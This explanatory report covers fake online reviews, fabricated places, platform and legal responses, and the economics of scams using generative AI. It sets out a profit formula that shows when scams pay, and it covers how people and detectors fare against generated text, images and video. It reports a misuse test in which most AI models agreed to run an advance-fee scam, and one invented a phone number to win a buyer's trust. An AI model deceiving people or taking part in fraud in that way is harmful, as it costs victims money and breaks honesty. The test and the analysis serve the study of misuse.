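Restaurants that cheated on Yelp were more likely to have weak reputations, while the Amazon sellers were already well rated. The difference may come from the data available to each study. A restaurant with a bad review has an obvious reason to counter it with a fake good one, whereas sales of the Amazon products had typically been falling for weeks before sellers began recruiting reviewers.

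### What buyers lose

Sherry He and colleagues found that products' ratings fell after sellers stopped buying reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose, most of all among products listed for fewer than 60 days. Two months after the buying stopped, one-star reviews made up more than 20% of these young products' ratings. This is evidence against an argument some economists have made that bought reviews might do no harm. They reasoned that the seller of a good new product might buy a few reviews to attract its first customers, much as another seller would buy an advert, and then keep the high rating honestly.

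Akesson, Hahn, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, estimated how much money shoppers lose to fake reviews by asking about 10,000 people in Britain to shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each person chose among five products at the same price, one of them worse than the rest. People who saw fake praise for the worst product were more likely to choose it. The researchers estimated the loss at about 12 cents for every dollar spent. That figure applies to shoppers choosing among only five products, one of them bad and heavily promoted, so multiplying it by all online spending would be a mistake.

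A short lesson about fake reviews cut the loss by 44%, and the fakes had less effect on people who already distrusted reviews. But a reader who discounts every good review also discounts the true ones. Mayzlin and colleagues used a mathematical model to examine an extreme case, in which customers know how much businesses cheat and correct for it perfectly. Customers then choose exactly as they would without the fakes. Yet every business still has to pay for fakes, because customers subtract the expected amount from every rating, which would make an honest four-star hotel look like a worse one.

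Real customers can't make that correction so precisely. They may trust a dishonest business too much and an honest new one too little. New restaurants with a few glowing reviews look the most suspicious.

### Proof of purchase, filters, warnings and lawsuits

Requiring proof of purchase would have stopped The Shed, since nobody could buy a meal there. It works much less well for Amazon, where paid reviewers bought the products and were then refunded. In the Facebook study, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted carried its "verified purchase" label. The label raised the price of a fake review from the £10 Butler was paid to something closer to the cost of the product, but many sellers could afford that.

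For a fabricated place, the effect of requiring reviewers to have made a purchase depends on who handles the payment. If a booking site takes the money and holds it until the guest arrives, a fraudster who wants verified reviews has to make false bookings and pay the site's commission on each one. If visitors pay at the door, or don't pay at all, the site has no purchase to verify. The requirement also reduces the number of honest reviews. In Mayzlin and colleagues' sample, the average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on Tripadvisor, though Expedia's purchase requirement was probably not the only reason.

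Filters do the most good when they catch a review before it appears. Tripadvisor (2025) reported that its software rejected 7.3% of the reviews submitted in 2024 and sent another 4.9% to human moderators. According to NBC DFW, members disputed 244,000 reviews that got through, and Tripadvisor removed 28% of those. Members usually have only the text to go on, while the company can see which accounts share a device or praise the same group of hotels.

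That matters more as fluent text gets easier to produce. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 because it judged them to be AI-generated, and Yelp filtered out nearly half a million on the same grounds in 2025. These counts depend on how well each company recognises machine-written text, and they include reviews that were not bought. A guest who asks a chatbot to describe a real stay is not committing fraud in the usual sense, but Tripadvisor removes such reviews too, to avoid what its head of trust and safety called a "sea of sameness".

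A public warning penalises the business that benefits from bought reviews, whereas deleting a review only removes one of them. Yelp (2025) warned consumers about nearly 550 businesses involved in manipulating reviews in 2024, and added a history of past alerts to business pages so that earlier warnings stay visible. Google has started by warning businesses privately. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email* (2026) quotes messages telling businesses that Google had removed fake or incentivised reviews and might restrict their profiles if it found more. A warning can hurt an innocent business if a rival bought the reviews, so platforms need good evidence that the owner was responsible. Warnings also do little to deter someone who invented a business and can list it again under another name.

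Amazon also takes legal action against the people who arrange the reviews. It said that its legal actions in 2025 led to the closure of more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams, but it did not give separate figures for the two. A lawsuit against one broker can cut off thousands of sellers at once. But in the Facebook groups, many sellers dealt directly with reviewers, so there was often no broker to sue, and most of the sellers whom the researchers could locate were in China. Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* describes a coalition that Amazon founded with Tripadvisor, Booking.com, Trustpilot and others to share methods of detecting fakes. This could help when reviewers banned from one site move to another.

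He and colleagues suggested a penalty that Amazon could impose without going to court. Products kept their improved search positions long after Amazon had deleted many of their reviews. If Amazon also reversed those improvements, sellers would lose part of what they had paid for, even when the deletions came late.

### What removal figures leave out

The companies publish large numbers, but they count different things. In *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, for example, Google counts reviews that broke any of its policies, which would include insults and advertising as well as fakes.

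| Company and year | Reviews blocked, filtered or removed | Other figures for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million fraudulent reviews | 31.1 million reviews submitted |
| Amazon, 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | Billions of reviews analysed |
| Google Maps, 2025 | More than 292 million that broke any policy | More than 1 billion published |
| Yelp, 2025 | Nearly half a million suspected of being AI-generated | User account closures more than doubled, from 551,200 in 2024 |

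None of these counts shows how many fakes stayed online. Tripadvisor's 2.7 million is 8.7% of the reviews submitted in 2024. If all 2.7 million were fake and the company caught 90% of fakes, it missed 300,000, or about 1% of the reviews it left up. If it caught only half, it missed another 2.7 million, or nearly 10% of the reviews it left up.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2020, Tripadvisor identified 3.6% of submissions as fake, according to Hospitality Net's *Tripadvisor Content Moderation Transparency Report Reveals New Data*. The share had more than doubled by 2024. That could mean more fraud, better detection or a broader definition, and Tripadvisor's trust and safety chief told NBC DFW that improvements to the system were the bigger reason. Google's figures give conflicting signs of whether the problem is growing. Its total rose from the 240 million reported for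 2024 in Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*, while the number of accounts it restricted fell from more than 900,000 to about 782,000.

A company could estimate how many fake reviews it misses by taking a random sample of published reviews and thoroughly checking each one against booking records and account data. It could also hire people to post fakes, count how many stay up, and then delete them. Butler ran a crude version of the second test, and Tripadvisor did badly, though one listing isn't enough to estimate a rate. Outside researchers can identify sellers who buy reviews, as He and colleagues did, but they can't tell which of a product's reviews the seller paid for.

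### What the law now bans

Buying fake reviews was already unlawful in the United States as a deceptive practice. In February 2019, the FTC brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that had paid for fake reviews on Amazon, and in 2022 it sued Roomster partly over bought reviews. But the FTC had no easy way to make such companies pay. Courts had narrowed its power to recover money, including in its case against Credit Bureau Center, and it generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive act.

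The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in force since 21 October 2024, allows courts to impose civil penalties on companies that knowingly break it. The maximum was initially $51,744 per violation and rose to $53,088 in January 2025. The rule bans businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, which covers the refunds offered in the Facebook groups. A seller may still give away samples and ask for an honest opinion, as long as the reviewer discloses the gift where a reader would need to know. The rule covers AI-written reviews that misrepresent a customer or an experience, so it is not aimed at real guests who use a chatbot to tidy up a true account.

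The rule largely exempts websites that merely host customers' reviews. It would apply to the owner of a fictitious hotel who bought praise for it, but not to the travel site that displayed it. Owners who are already committing fraud have little reason to fear an additional penalty, especially if they are in another country.

Britain's ban on fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones took effect on 6 April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep such reviews off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, can decide for itself that a company has broken it and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Putting a duty on sites is better suited to fabricated places, because the site is usually easier to find than the person who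 invented the listing. A site can still miss some fakes and comply, since it only has to take reasonable steps.

The CMA had been investigating the large platforms under older law since 2020, and it obtained commitments from them around the time the ban took effect. In January 2025, Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught boosting their ratings and to block new reviews of them. In June, Amazon agreed to take tougher action against sellers and reviewers, including sellers who attach one product's good reviews to another. The CMA spent the first three months of the new regime mainly helping businesses comply with the review rules.

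The FTC also began with warnings. In December 2025, it wrote to ten companies about possible violations of its rule, without formally accusing any of them. That month, it also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce a detailed review from very little information. The order had barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service, after the FTC complained in 2024 that some customers had used the tool to generate tens of thousands of reviews. Under new leadership, the agency decided that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A business that posts invented reviews still breaks the rule, whatever tool it uses to write them.

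## What generative media does to the cost of fabrication

A tool like Rytr's makes a fake review cheaper to write. Other generative models do the same for a picture of a market or a conversation with an imaginary landlord, but a fraudster has other costs too. A short formula for the profit from one lure separates the costs that these models reduce from the ones they don't:

Profit = N·m + N·r·(s·L − c) − F − A

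| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of a fake flat |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people who see the lure | Everyone who opens the advert |
| m | Revenue per view | Usually nothing |
| r | Share of viewers who reply | Those who email to ask about the flat |
| s | Share of repliers who pay | Those who send a deposit |
| L | Loss per victim | The deposit and perhaps a month's rent |
| c | Cost of handling one reply | Time or software spent answering emails |
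| F | Cost of making the lure | Writing the advert and finding pictures |
| A | Cost of accounts and adverts | Email addresses, profiles and any paid promotion |

N·m is engagement revenue. The next term is what victims pay, minus the cost of answering everyone who replied, including people who never pay. The formula leaves out the risk of prison and counts everything victims lose as the fraudster's income, although money launderers usually take a share.

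### Two illustrative examples

Suppose a platform pays $0.50 per 1,000 views, and someone posts a video of a fake attraction from a free account and never deals with viewers. Their only cost is making the video. If that costs $50, they need 100,000 views to break even, but if it costs $1, they need only 2,000.

A video that costs $50 to make has to show something many people might care about, such as Buckingham Palace, to earn back its cost. At $1, even a video of a hot spring outside a small town could do so. A low cost also lets a maker produce many videos in the hope that one succeeds, because a few posts get most of the views. A thousand videos at $1 each need two million views in total to break even, and one popular video can get them all. At that rate of $0.50 per thousand views, the Facebook post with 40 million views that DiResta and Goldstein found would have earned $20,000.

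The second example is a fake flat, which earns nothing from views. Suppose each victim loses $1,000, the median loss that renters report to the FTC. Replies are worth answering only if s·L exceeds c, so the share of repliers who pay must exceed c ÷ L. If answering each reply takes $20 of labor, more than 2% of repliers must pay, or one in 50. If software cuts the cost to $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The fraudster still has to cover F and A out of what is left.

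The rental scams on Craigslist in 2014 roughly fit this pattern. Researchers found far more adverts for the low-paying credit-report scheme than cloned listings. The credit-report scheme used automated replies, while scammers who cloned listings had to talk each renter into sending a deposit. Clones were also harder to detect, which may explain part of the difference.

### What generation costs in 2026

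The $1 price for the video in the first example is a little low. Google charged $0.50 a second for its Veo 2 model, according to Tech.co's *Google’s New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. Veo 3, which adds sound, cost $0.75 a second until Google cut the price to $0.40, as AiNews reported in *Google Cuts Veo 3 Video AI Pricing, Adds Vertical and 1080p Support*. A cheaper version, Veo 3.1 Lite, started at $0.05 a second, according to *Veo 3.1 Lite Pricing Explained*, a blog post by the video-generation company VO3 AI.

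The Kuak Skyride video lasted nearly three minutes. At those prices, 180 seconds would have cost $135 with the original Veo 3 and $9 with Veo 3.1 Lite, so the break-even point falls from 270,000 views to 18,000. Throwing away clips that go wrong would raise the real cost, while a subscription could lower it. Subscriptions started at $19.99 a month in June 2026, according to PriceMyAI's *Google Veo (Flow) Pricing*.

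Editing time probably costs more than the clips do. Four hours of editing at $5 an hour comes to $20, and a further cut in Google's prices would not reduce that. The video is still far cheaper to make with a generator than without one, which would have taken actors, a set and someone skilled in visual effects. If that had cost $5,000, the maker would have needed ten million views to earn it back.

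Pictures are cheaper to generate than videos. In August 2025, Google charged about four cents for a picture from its Gemini 2.5 Flash Image model, which 80 views would earn back at the rate in the example. Before image generators, someone with photo-editing software could put stalls in front of a palace in an hour or two, so generation saves less on a single picture than on a video.

The best recent figures on conversation come from a test of whether AI models would run a common scam. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) told ten models to play someone giving away patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace. The "seller" asked for a delivery fee of $70 in advance, or $35 if the buyer hesitated. The same model also played the buyer, who wanted the furniture and ranged from credulous to guarded. Buyers paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations.

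Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each. If a fraudster pays 1.5 cents to handle a reply and collects $35 from each victim, the scam covers its conversation costs when one replier in about 2,300 pays. If handling a reply cost $20, more than half of repliers would have to pay. Cheap conversation therefore makes the biggest difference to small frauds, which could never have brought in enough to pay for much of a person's time.

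A fake landlord needs a longer conversation. Because a model processes the whole exchange again before each reply, ten times as many messages could cost up to a hundred times as much, or $1.50 per conversation. At $1,000 per victim, the fraudster would still break even if only 0.15% of repliers paid.

These costs are more useful than the 61% success rate. Squire's buyers were models that had been told to pay once certain conditions were met, and they knew they were in a simulation, so the study provides little evidence of how many people would pay. It does show that refusals are a weak barrier, because eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and a fraudster can choose one of those. Grok, from xAI, refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus usually agreed to take payment on delivery instead.

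For criminal groups that use forced labour, the saving is smaller. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. Interviewees said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model. The interviews ended in 2025, and romance scams take weeks of messages, so this finding doesn't conflict with Squire's figure of 1.5 cents. Model prices also fall quickly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on hacking, cites estimates that the cost of a given level of language-model performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold in three years.

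### Why some scams sound absurd

If answering replies takes a lot of work, a scammer may do better with a story that few people believe. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) treated the scammer's problem as one of false positives, people who take up the scammer's time but never pay. Most people find a far-fetched email about West African riches comical and ignore it. The few who answer are unusually likely to pay, so the scammer wastes less time on false positives.

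In the formula, an absurd story lowers r but raises s. Suppose a million people see each of two stories, and every victim loses $1,000. The numbers below are invented and leave out F and A.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay | 100 | 50 |
| Profit if a reply costs $20 | −$100,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit if a reply costs $0.20 | $98,000 | $49,900 |

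A plausible story finds twice as many victims as an absurd one, but it loses money when people answer the emails. If cheap software answers them instead, the plausible story earns about twice as much as the absurd one. On this calculation, scammers who automate their conversations no longer have a reason to sound absurd.

Herley also described two problems that scammers face when potential victims are rare. They can profitably pursue only the most promising people, so a tenfold fall in the number of potential victims can mean a thousandfold fall in the number found. They also have to find many victims to learn how to recognise them. Software that can talk to almost everyone could ease both problems.

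But people who don't pay can cost a scammer money beyond the cost of conversation, by reporting profiles to the platform, warning others and giving account numbers to banks. Gressel and colleagues were told that scammers often buy identities for their profiles, at $70 to $100 each. If each lost profile costs $85, the absurd story becomes more profitable again when more than about 6% of the people who don't pay cause the loss of a profile. That is a high rate, since one report rarely closes an account and one account can handle many conversations. But losing a bank account would cost much more than $85.

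The compounds still filtered out unpromising targets. Gressel and colleagues found that workers asked about jobs, family and investments in the first few conversations and dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts. They passed the rest to senior staff, who handled the final request for money. There were too few senior staff to deal with everyone. The filtering had moved from the opening message into the conversation, where a model can do much of it. A scammer can then open with a believable story and still pass only the best prospects to a human worker.

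A fake landlord can also filter out cautious renters. The advert looks ordinary, but the demand for a deposit before a viewing puts them off. People who earn money from views of fake attractions don't need a filter, because they don't have to answer the viewers. The handstand in the Skyride video is therefore unlikely to be a way of selecting gullible people.

### Copied flats and generated flats

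Copying a real rental advert was almost free before generative AI, so the technology could do little to lower the cost of fabrication. Generating pictures of a flat can even cost slightly more, since eight pictures at four cents each cost 32 cents and copying a landlord's photographs costs nothing.

The 32 cents buys the fraudster original pictures. A website that looks for duplicates typically reduces each picture to a short code and compares it with the codes of earlier pictures. The code is designed so that a resized or slightly cropped copy produces nearly the same one. A generated picture of a kitchen has no earlier copy, so neither this check nor a renter's reverse image search finds a match.

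The benefit appears mainly in N and A in the formula. If viewers arrived at a steady rate and a site took 13 hours to remove a clone but 39 to remove an original listing, the original would reach three times as many people. The fraudster would also lose fewer accounts.

The advantage disappears if the fraudster reuses the pictures, because the second advert duplicates the first. Making a new set for each of 500 adverts would cost $160, which is affordable for someone collecting deposits but not for a scheme that earns a few dollars from each successful advert.

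### Costs that remain

Accounts now cost much more than conversations. For the price of one $85 profile, a fraudster could run about 5,600 conversations at Squire's prices. Criminals can buy most of what they need ready-made. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes underground markets, many of them Chinese-language, where sellers supply social media profiles, lists of phone numbers and money laundering. These markets lower the cost of accounts, but they don't depend on generative AI, and platforms can raise that cost again by closing accounts faster.

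A lure also needs an audience. Generating many videos doesn't guarantee viewers, and a new account has few followers. The maker can buy adverts or an established account, or hope that the ranking system shows the post to strangers.

Fraudsters also need a way to receive the money and move it before a bank freezes it. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, reported that banks refunded 61% of what customers lost in 2025 to authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer. The criminals still keep the money after a refund unless the bank recovers it, so refunds don't change any term in the formula, whereas blocking a payment reduces s.

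Trust is harder to measure in money. In Squire's test, the guarded buyer refused to pay a stranger who gave no phone number, full name or other sign that they could be found, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played its role. Some sellers got around this by inventing an identity. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the guarded buyer a phone number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16.

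That result makes trust look easier to win than it is. The instructions did not allow phone calls, so the buyer could not call the number and discover that it was fake. A real buyer could call, so a fraudster would need a working phone and someone, or a voice model, to answer it. Renters can ask for a viewing, which is harder to fake. A fabricated business may also need reviews, and on Amazon each one costs the seller nearly as much as the product.

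### When everyone can fake a Christmas market

The examples so far treat each lure separately, but fabricators compete for the same people. Suppose posts about fake Christmas markets in London get 100,000 views in a season, worth $50 at $0.50 per 1,000 views. If each fake costs $50 to make, only one maker can break even, but if it costs $1, up to 50 makers can, with 2,000 views each.

The number of fakes has then risen fifty-fold, while total views and revenue haven't changed. The makers as a group are no better off, because they spend the whole $50 making fakes. Tourists may be worse off even though they see no more fake posts than before, because posts from 50 accounts are more convincing and harder to remove than posts from one.

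Total views could still grow if fabricators move to small towns and minor festivals that nobody had bothered to fake, or shrink if people stop believing such posts. Where fabricators buy adverts, more bidders push up the price, so part of what fabricators save on F goes to the platform as a higher A.

In rental fraud, fabricators compete for deposits. A renter who has lost $1,000 to one fake landlord is unlikely to send another $1,000 to the next, so doubling the number of fake adverts should less than double the number of victims. Renters also grow more suspicious, which lowers s, the share of replies that lead to a deposit. A fraudster who spends $20 on each reply must stop once s falls below 2%, but one who spends $0.20 can continue. By then, honest landlords will also have trouble gaining renters' trust.

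### What the fraud figures show

If the model is right, cheaper generation should increase the number of attempts more than the amount lost, and make small frauds more common. This is hard to test because official figures mostly count frauds that succeeded. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Mai (2026) writes that systematic evidence on how AI might facilitate these crimes is lacking, and that incident reports rarely name the AI model involved. None of the figures below counts fabricated places separately.

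The most quoted evidence that AI makes fraud more productive comes from Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. Burns Koven, its head of cyber threat intelligence, testified that scams with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. They also received about nine times as many transfers a day. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets this as the same operation reaching more people and persuading more of them.

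But the company compared different operations, and large, well-organised groups are more likely to buy AI tools. Other figures in the same testimony suggest that this difference between groups matters a great deal. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and those that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective. Buying accounts is unlikely to multiply anyone's income by 238, so that figure must largely reflect who buys them.

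The comparison group probably used AI too. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. An ordinary subscription wouldn't appear as a cryptocurrency payment to a Chinese vendor. AI use in the comparison group would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is, while the difference in the size of the groups makes it look larger. The $3.2 million figure isn't enough to tell which error is greater.

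An experiment by Gressel and colleagues avoids that problem. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners, a person and an AI system posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the person. This is some evidence that automation can raise s as well as lower c. But the difference amounts to about six people, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training rather than experienced scammers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending a deposit.

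*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, quotes a 370% increase in reports to the UK's national fraud reporting service that identified AI as an enabler. The figure measures the number of reports, not the amount of money lost, and part of the increase may come from victims and police becoming more likely to suspect AI.

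The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 such complaints out of more than a million (about 2%), and $893 million in AI-related losses out of $20.877 billion (about 4%). The average loss in an AI-related complaint was therefore about twice the overall average, but the type of fraud may explain this. Investment scams, which can take someone's life savings, accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

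That leaves $261 million for every other type of crime. The closest category to a fake shop or market pitch is non-payment and non-delivery, where the FBI centre (IC3) puts total losses at $503 million, with or without AI. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. A complaint enters the count only if it mentions AI, and many victims can't tell whether a fraudster used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that embarrassment can stop victims from reporting AI-enabled fraud.

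British banking figures cover fraud whether or not anyone spots AI, and they mostly contradict the prediction about small frauds. UK Finance reported that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while cases rose only 7%. The average loss per case therefore rose about 11%, partly because losses to investment fraud rose 40%. But the average loss also rose for purchase scams, in which people pay for something that never arrives. In the first half of 2025, losses to these scams rose 10% while cases fell 7%, according to Take Five (2025), the banks' fraud-awareness campaign.

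Losses to authorised fraud rose another 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while the number of unauthorised frauds, such as those using stolen card details, fell 17%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Easier persuasion and better card security could equally well explain why criminals would move from stealing card details to talking victims into paying.

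The prediction fits best with a report from Open Banking (2026), the body behind the system that lets apps start payments directly from British bank accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, the average loss per fraud case on that system fell to £676, which Open Banking interpreted as a sign of more frequent but smaller frauds. This figure covers only one quarter and one payment system, and firms told Open Banking that fraud was growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

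The banking figures leave out fake adverts that nobody lost money to, so attempts could have multiplied without affecting them. To count attempts, researchers have to collect the adverts themselves, as the Craigslist researchers did in 2014. Repeating that study in the same 20 cities would show whether the share of fake listings has risen above 1.4%, but it would require new ways to find fake adverts that no longer share a template.

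## Whether people and software can spot generated reviews and pictures

People were bad at recognising fake reviews long before language models could write them. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each to imagine they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review in a guest's name. The researchers mixed these with 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They scored 62%, 57% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%, and only the first score is clearly better than luck. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake.

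A simple program did much better, classifying nearly 90% of the reviews correctly after learning which words and phrases were more common in the fakes. But its task was narrow, because the fakes all came from people following the same instructions about the same few hotels.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people could tell real reviews from machine-written ones. They took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write 25 more, with instructions to vary the length, keep the tone casual and make some spelling mistakes. The 288 British adults who judged all 50 were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They called about two-thirds of both the human-written and the generated reviews real.

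The participants also tended to mistake enthusiastic, highly rated reviews for fakes, so fake complaints were more likely to fool them. This could help a hotel that posts fake complaints about a competitor.

Seven language models scored between 36% and 50% on the same test. Most classified nearly every review as real, and o1 identified only about 1% of its own fakes. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The test was also small, and some of the "real" Amazon reviews may have been bought.

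People did slightly better in a larger test from 2026. *Text editions*, from Bot or Not?, gives results from a Lancaster University quiz in which each player judges 15 positive hotel reviews. By 20 July 2026, the average score over 7,066 responses was 64.8%, again compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the fakes were generated by simply asking for a positive review, which probably makes them easier to spot than Meng's. The players also chose to take part, many after reading about the quiz in The Guardian, so they may know more about AI than most people.

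Articles, rather than reviews, sent people to the Dublin parade and the Weldborough springs, but longer generated texts don't seem to be much easier to spot. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written a news article, even when the machine was a small model.

### Landscapes and city scenes

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a week of play in Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not". In August 2024, about 12,500 players judged some 287,000 pictures and were right 62% of the time, which the researchers called only slightly better than flipping a coin. About two-thirds of the pictures were generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have done better, scoring about 68%.

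Players did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes, the kind of picture most fabricated places need. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) gives success rates of 65% for faces and 59% for landscapes, while Neowin gives 59% to 61% for natural and urban scenes. The researchers attribute the difference to people being very good at recognising faces, so they notice when one is slightly wrong. Few people would notice a misplaced tree in a forest they have never visited. However, the gap is only about six percentage points, and the researchers did not match the pictures for difficulty.

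Players did even worse on photographs in which software had replaced one object with a generated one, getting fewer than half of them right. Someone could use the same technique to add market stalls to a real photograph of a palace. Most of the picture would be authentic, including the parts a suspicious viewer might compare with a map or another photograph.

The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of players recognised a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan as real. The light in it looked unnatural, and a fast shutter had frozen the helicopter's blades. People could also mistake a good photograph of a real Christmas market at dusk for a generated one.

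Results from other picture tests vary widely with the choice of pictures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used difficult examples, mostly simple portraits, and 165 users scored 54%. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that 34% of 15,205 participants got at least nine of their first ten pictures right. Random guessing would achieve that about 1% of the time, which means many people can spot many fakes. But everyone in these tests knew they were looking for fakes, unlike someone scrolling through Instagram for ideas for a day out. The Microsoft quiz also used generators from 2024 or earlier, and its researchers expected people to do worse with newer ones.

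### Video

Generated video is no easier to spot. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average they predicted their own scores accurately, but they overestimated how well they would do compared with other people.

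Overconfident participants also said they were more willing to share the clips with family or friends. This is only an association, and the researchers did not observe actual sharing. If overconfident people do share more, that would help explain how a fake market reaches someone like Lucas, the Frenchman in London who heard about it from friends.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared how well people spot generated video in different kinds of scene. Its 87 participants judged 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time. They recognised only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from a written prompt, but there were just six of those. They also did badly on real footage of natural environments, calling it real only about 48% of the time. The paper concludes that people generally lean towards assuming that a clip is synthetic. Its totals suggest a slight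 lean the other way, since participants called 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the generated ones AI, though scenery was an exception.

How often people spot generated video also depends on which generator made it. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 reviewers judge thousands of clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The reviewers recognised 76% of the clips from the generator that was easiest to detect, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also mistook 23% of the real videos for generated ones.

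### How detectors work

Software can pick up patterns that people don't notice. One kind of text detector uses its own language model to calculate how probable a review's whole sequence of words is, because language models mostly pick likely words. For example, after "the room was clean and", "comfortable" is much more likely than "rectangular".

A review's log-probability means little by itself, because some subjects are more predictable than others. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) tests Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text with alternatives that a model generates. In an invented example, a review has a log-probability of −60, while the alternatives average −75 and typically vary by 6. The review is more predictable than expected by 15, or 2.5 times the typical variation, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

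This method works without labelled examples, but the text must be long enough. Meng and colleagues found that Amazon reviews in their sample averaged just 30 words. Real guests also write predictable phrases such as "great location, friendly staff", and a fraudster can ask the model for slang and typing errors.

The other main kind is a *learned classifier*, which is what Ott and colleagues built. Developers train it on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine" until it can tell them apart, and it will use any difference it finds. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach generated 78,724 reviews of the kind found on Google Maps, which contained on average about 21 more punctuation marks than the human ones. A classifier could learn to rely on punctuation counts, which a new prompt could make useless.

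Picture detectors look for traces of the generator. Many generators enlarge an image from a smaller internal version, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a camera wouldn't produce. The scene itself hides these traces, so a detector has to remove most of it first. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a detector that does this in several ways:

- It subtracts from each pixel the average of the three-by-three block around it. A pixel with a brightness of 120 in a block that averages 117 becomes 3, so a smooth sky almost disappears and fine texture remains.
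- It shrinks the picture to half size, enlarges it again and measures what has changed.
- It compares the red, green and blue values, which may not vary together as they would in a photograph.
- It applies a Fourier transform, which describes the picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes in light to fine grain. A faint repeating pattern that is invisible in the picture can stand out at one wavelength.

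A classifier learns which combinations of image measurements are typical of generated pictures. Video detectors can also check whether objects stay consistent from one frame to the next. Watermark readers instead look for a signal that the generator's developer added on purpose.

### New generators, compression and screenshots

A detector learns to recognize the traces left by the generators in its training data, but a new generator may leave different ones. Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and matched them with the same number of real pictures. Fifteen published detectors, used as released, scored between 39% and 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Most labeled almost every picture real. One correctly labeled 99.3% of the real pictures but only 0.1% of the generated ones.

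Training on a small part of the new collection raised that detector's score to 87%, so the traces still exist, but a detector needs retraining to find them. The researchers' own detector did best, at 88.5%. Its training pictures came from the same 26 generators as the test pictures, so this score does not measure how well it would detect pictures from a new generator.

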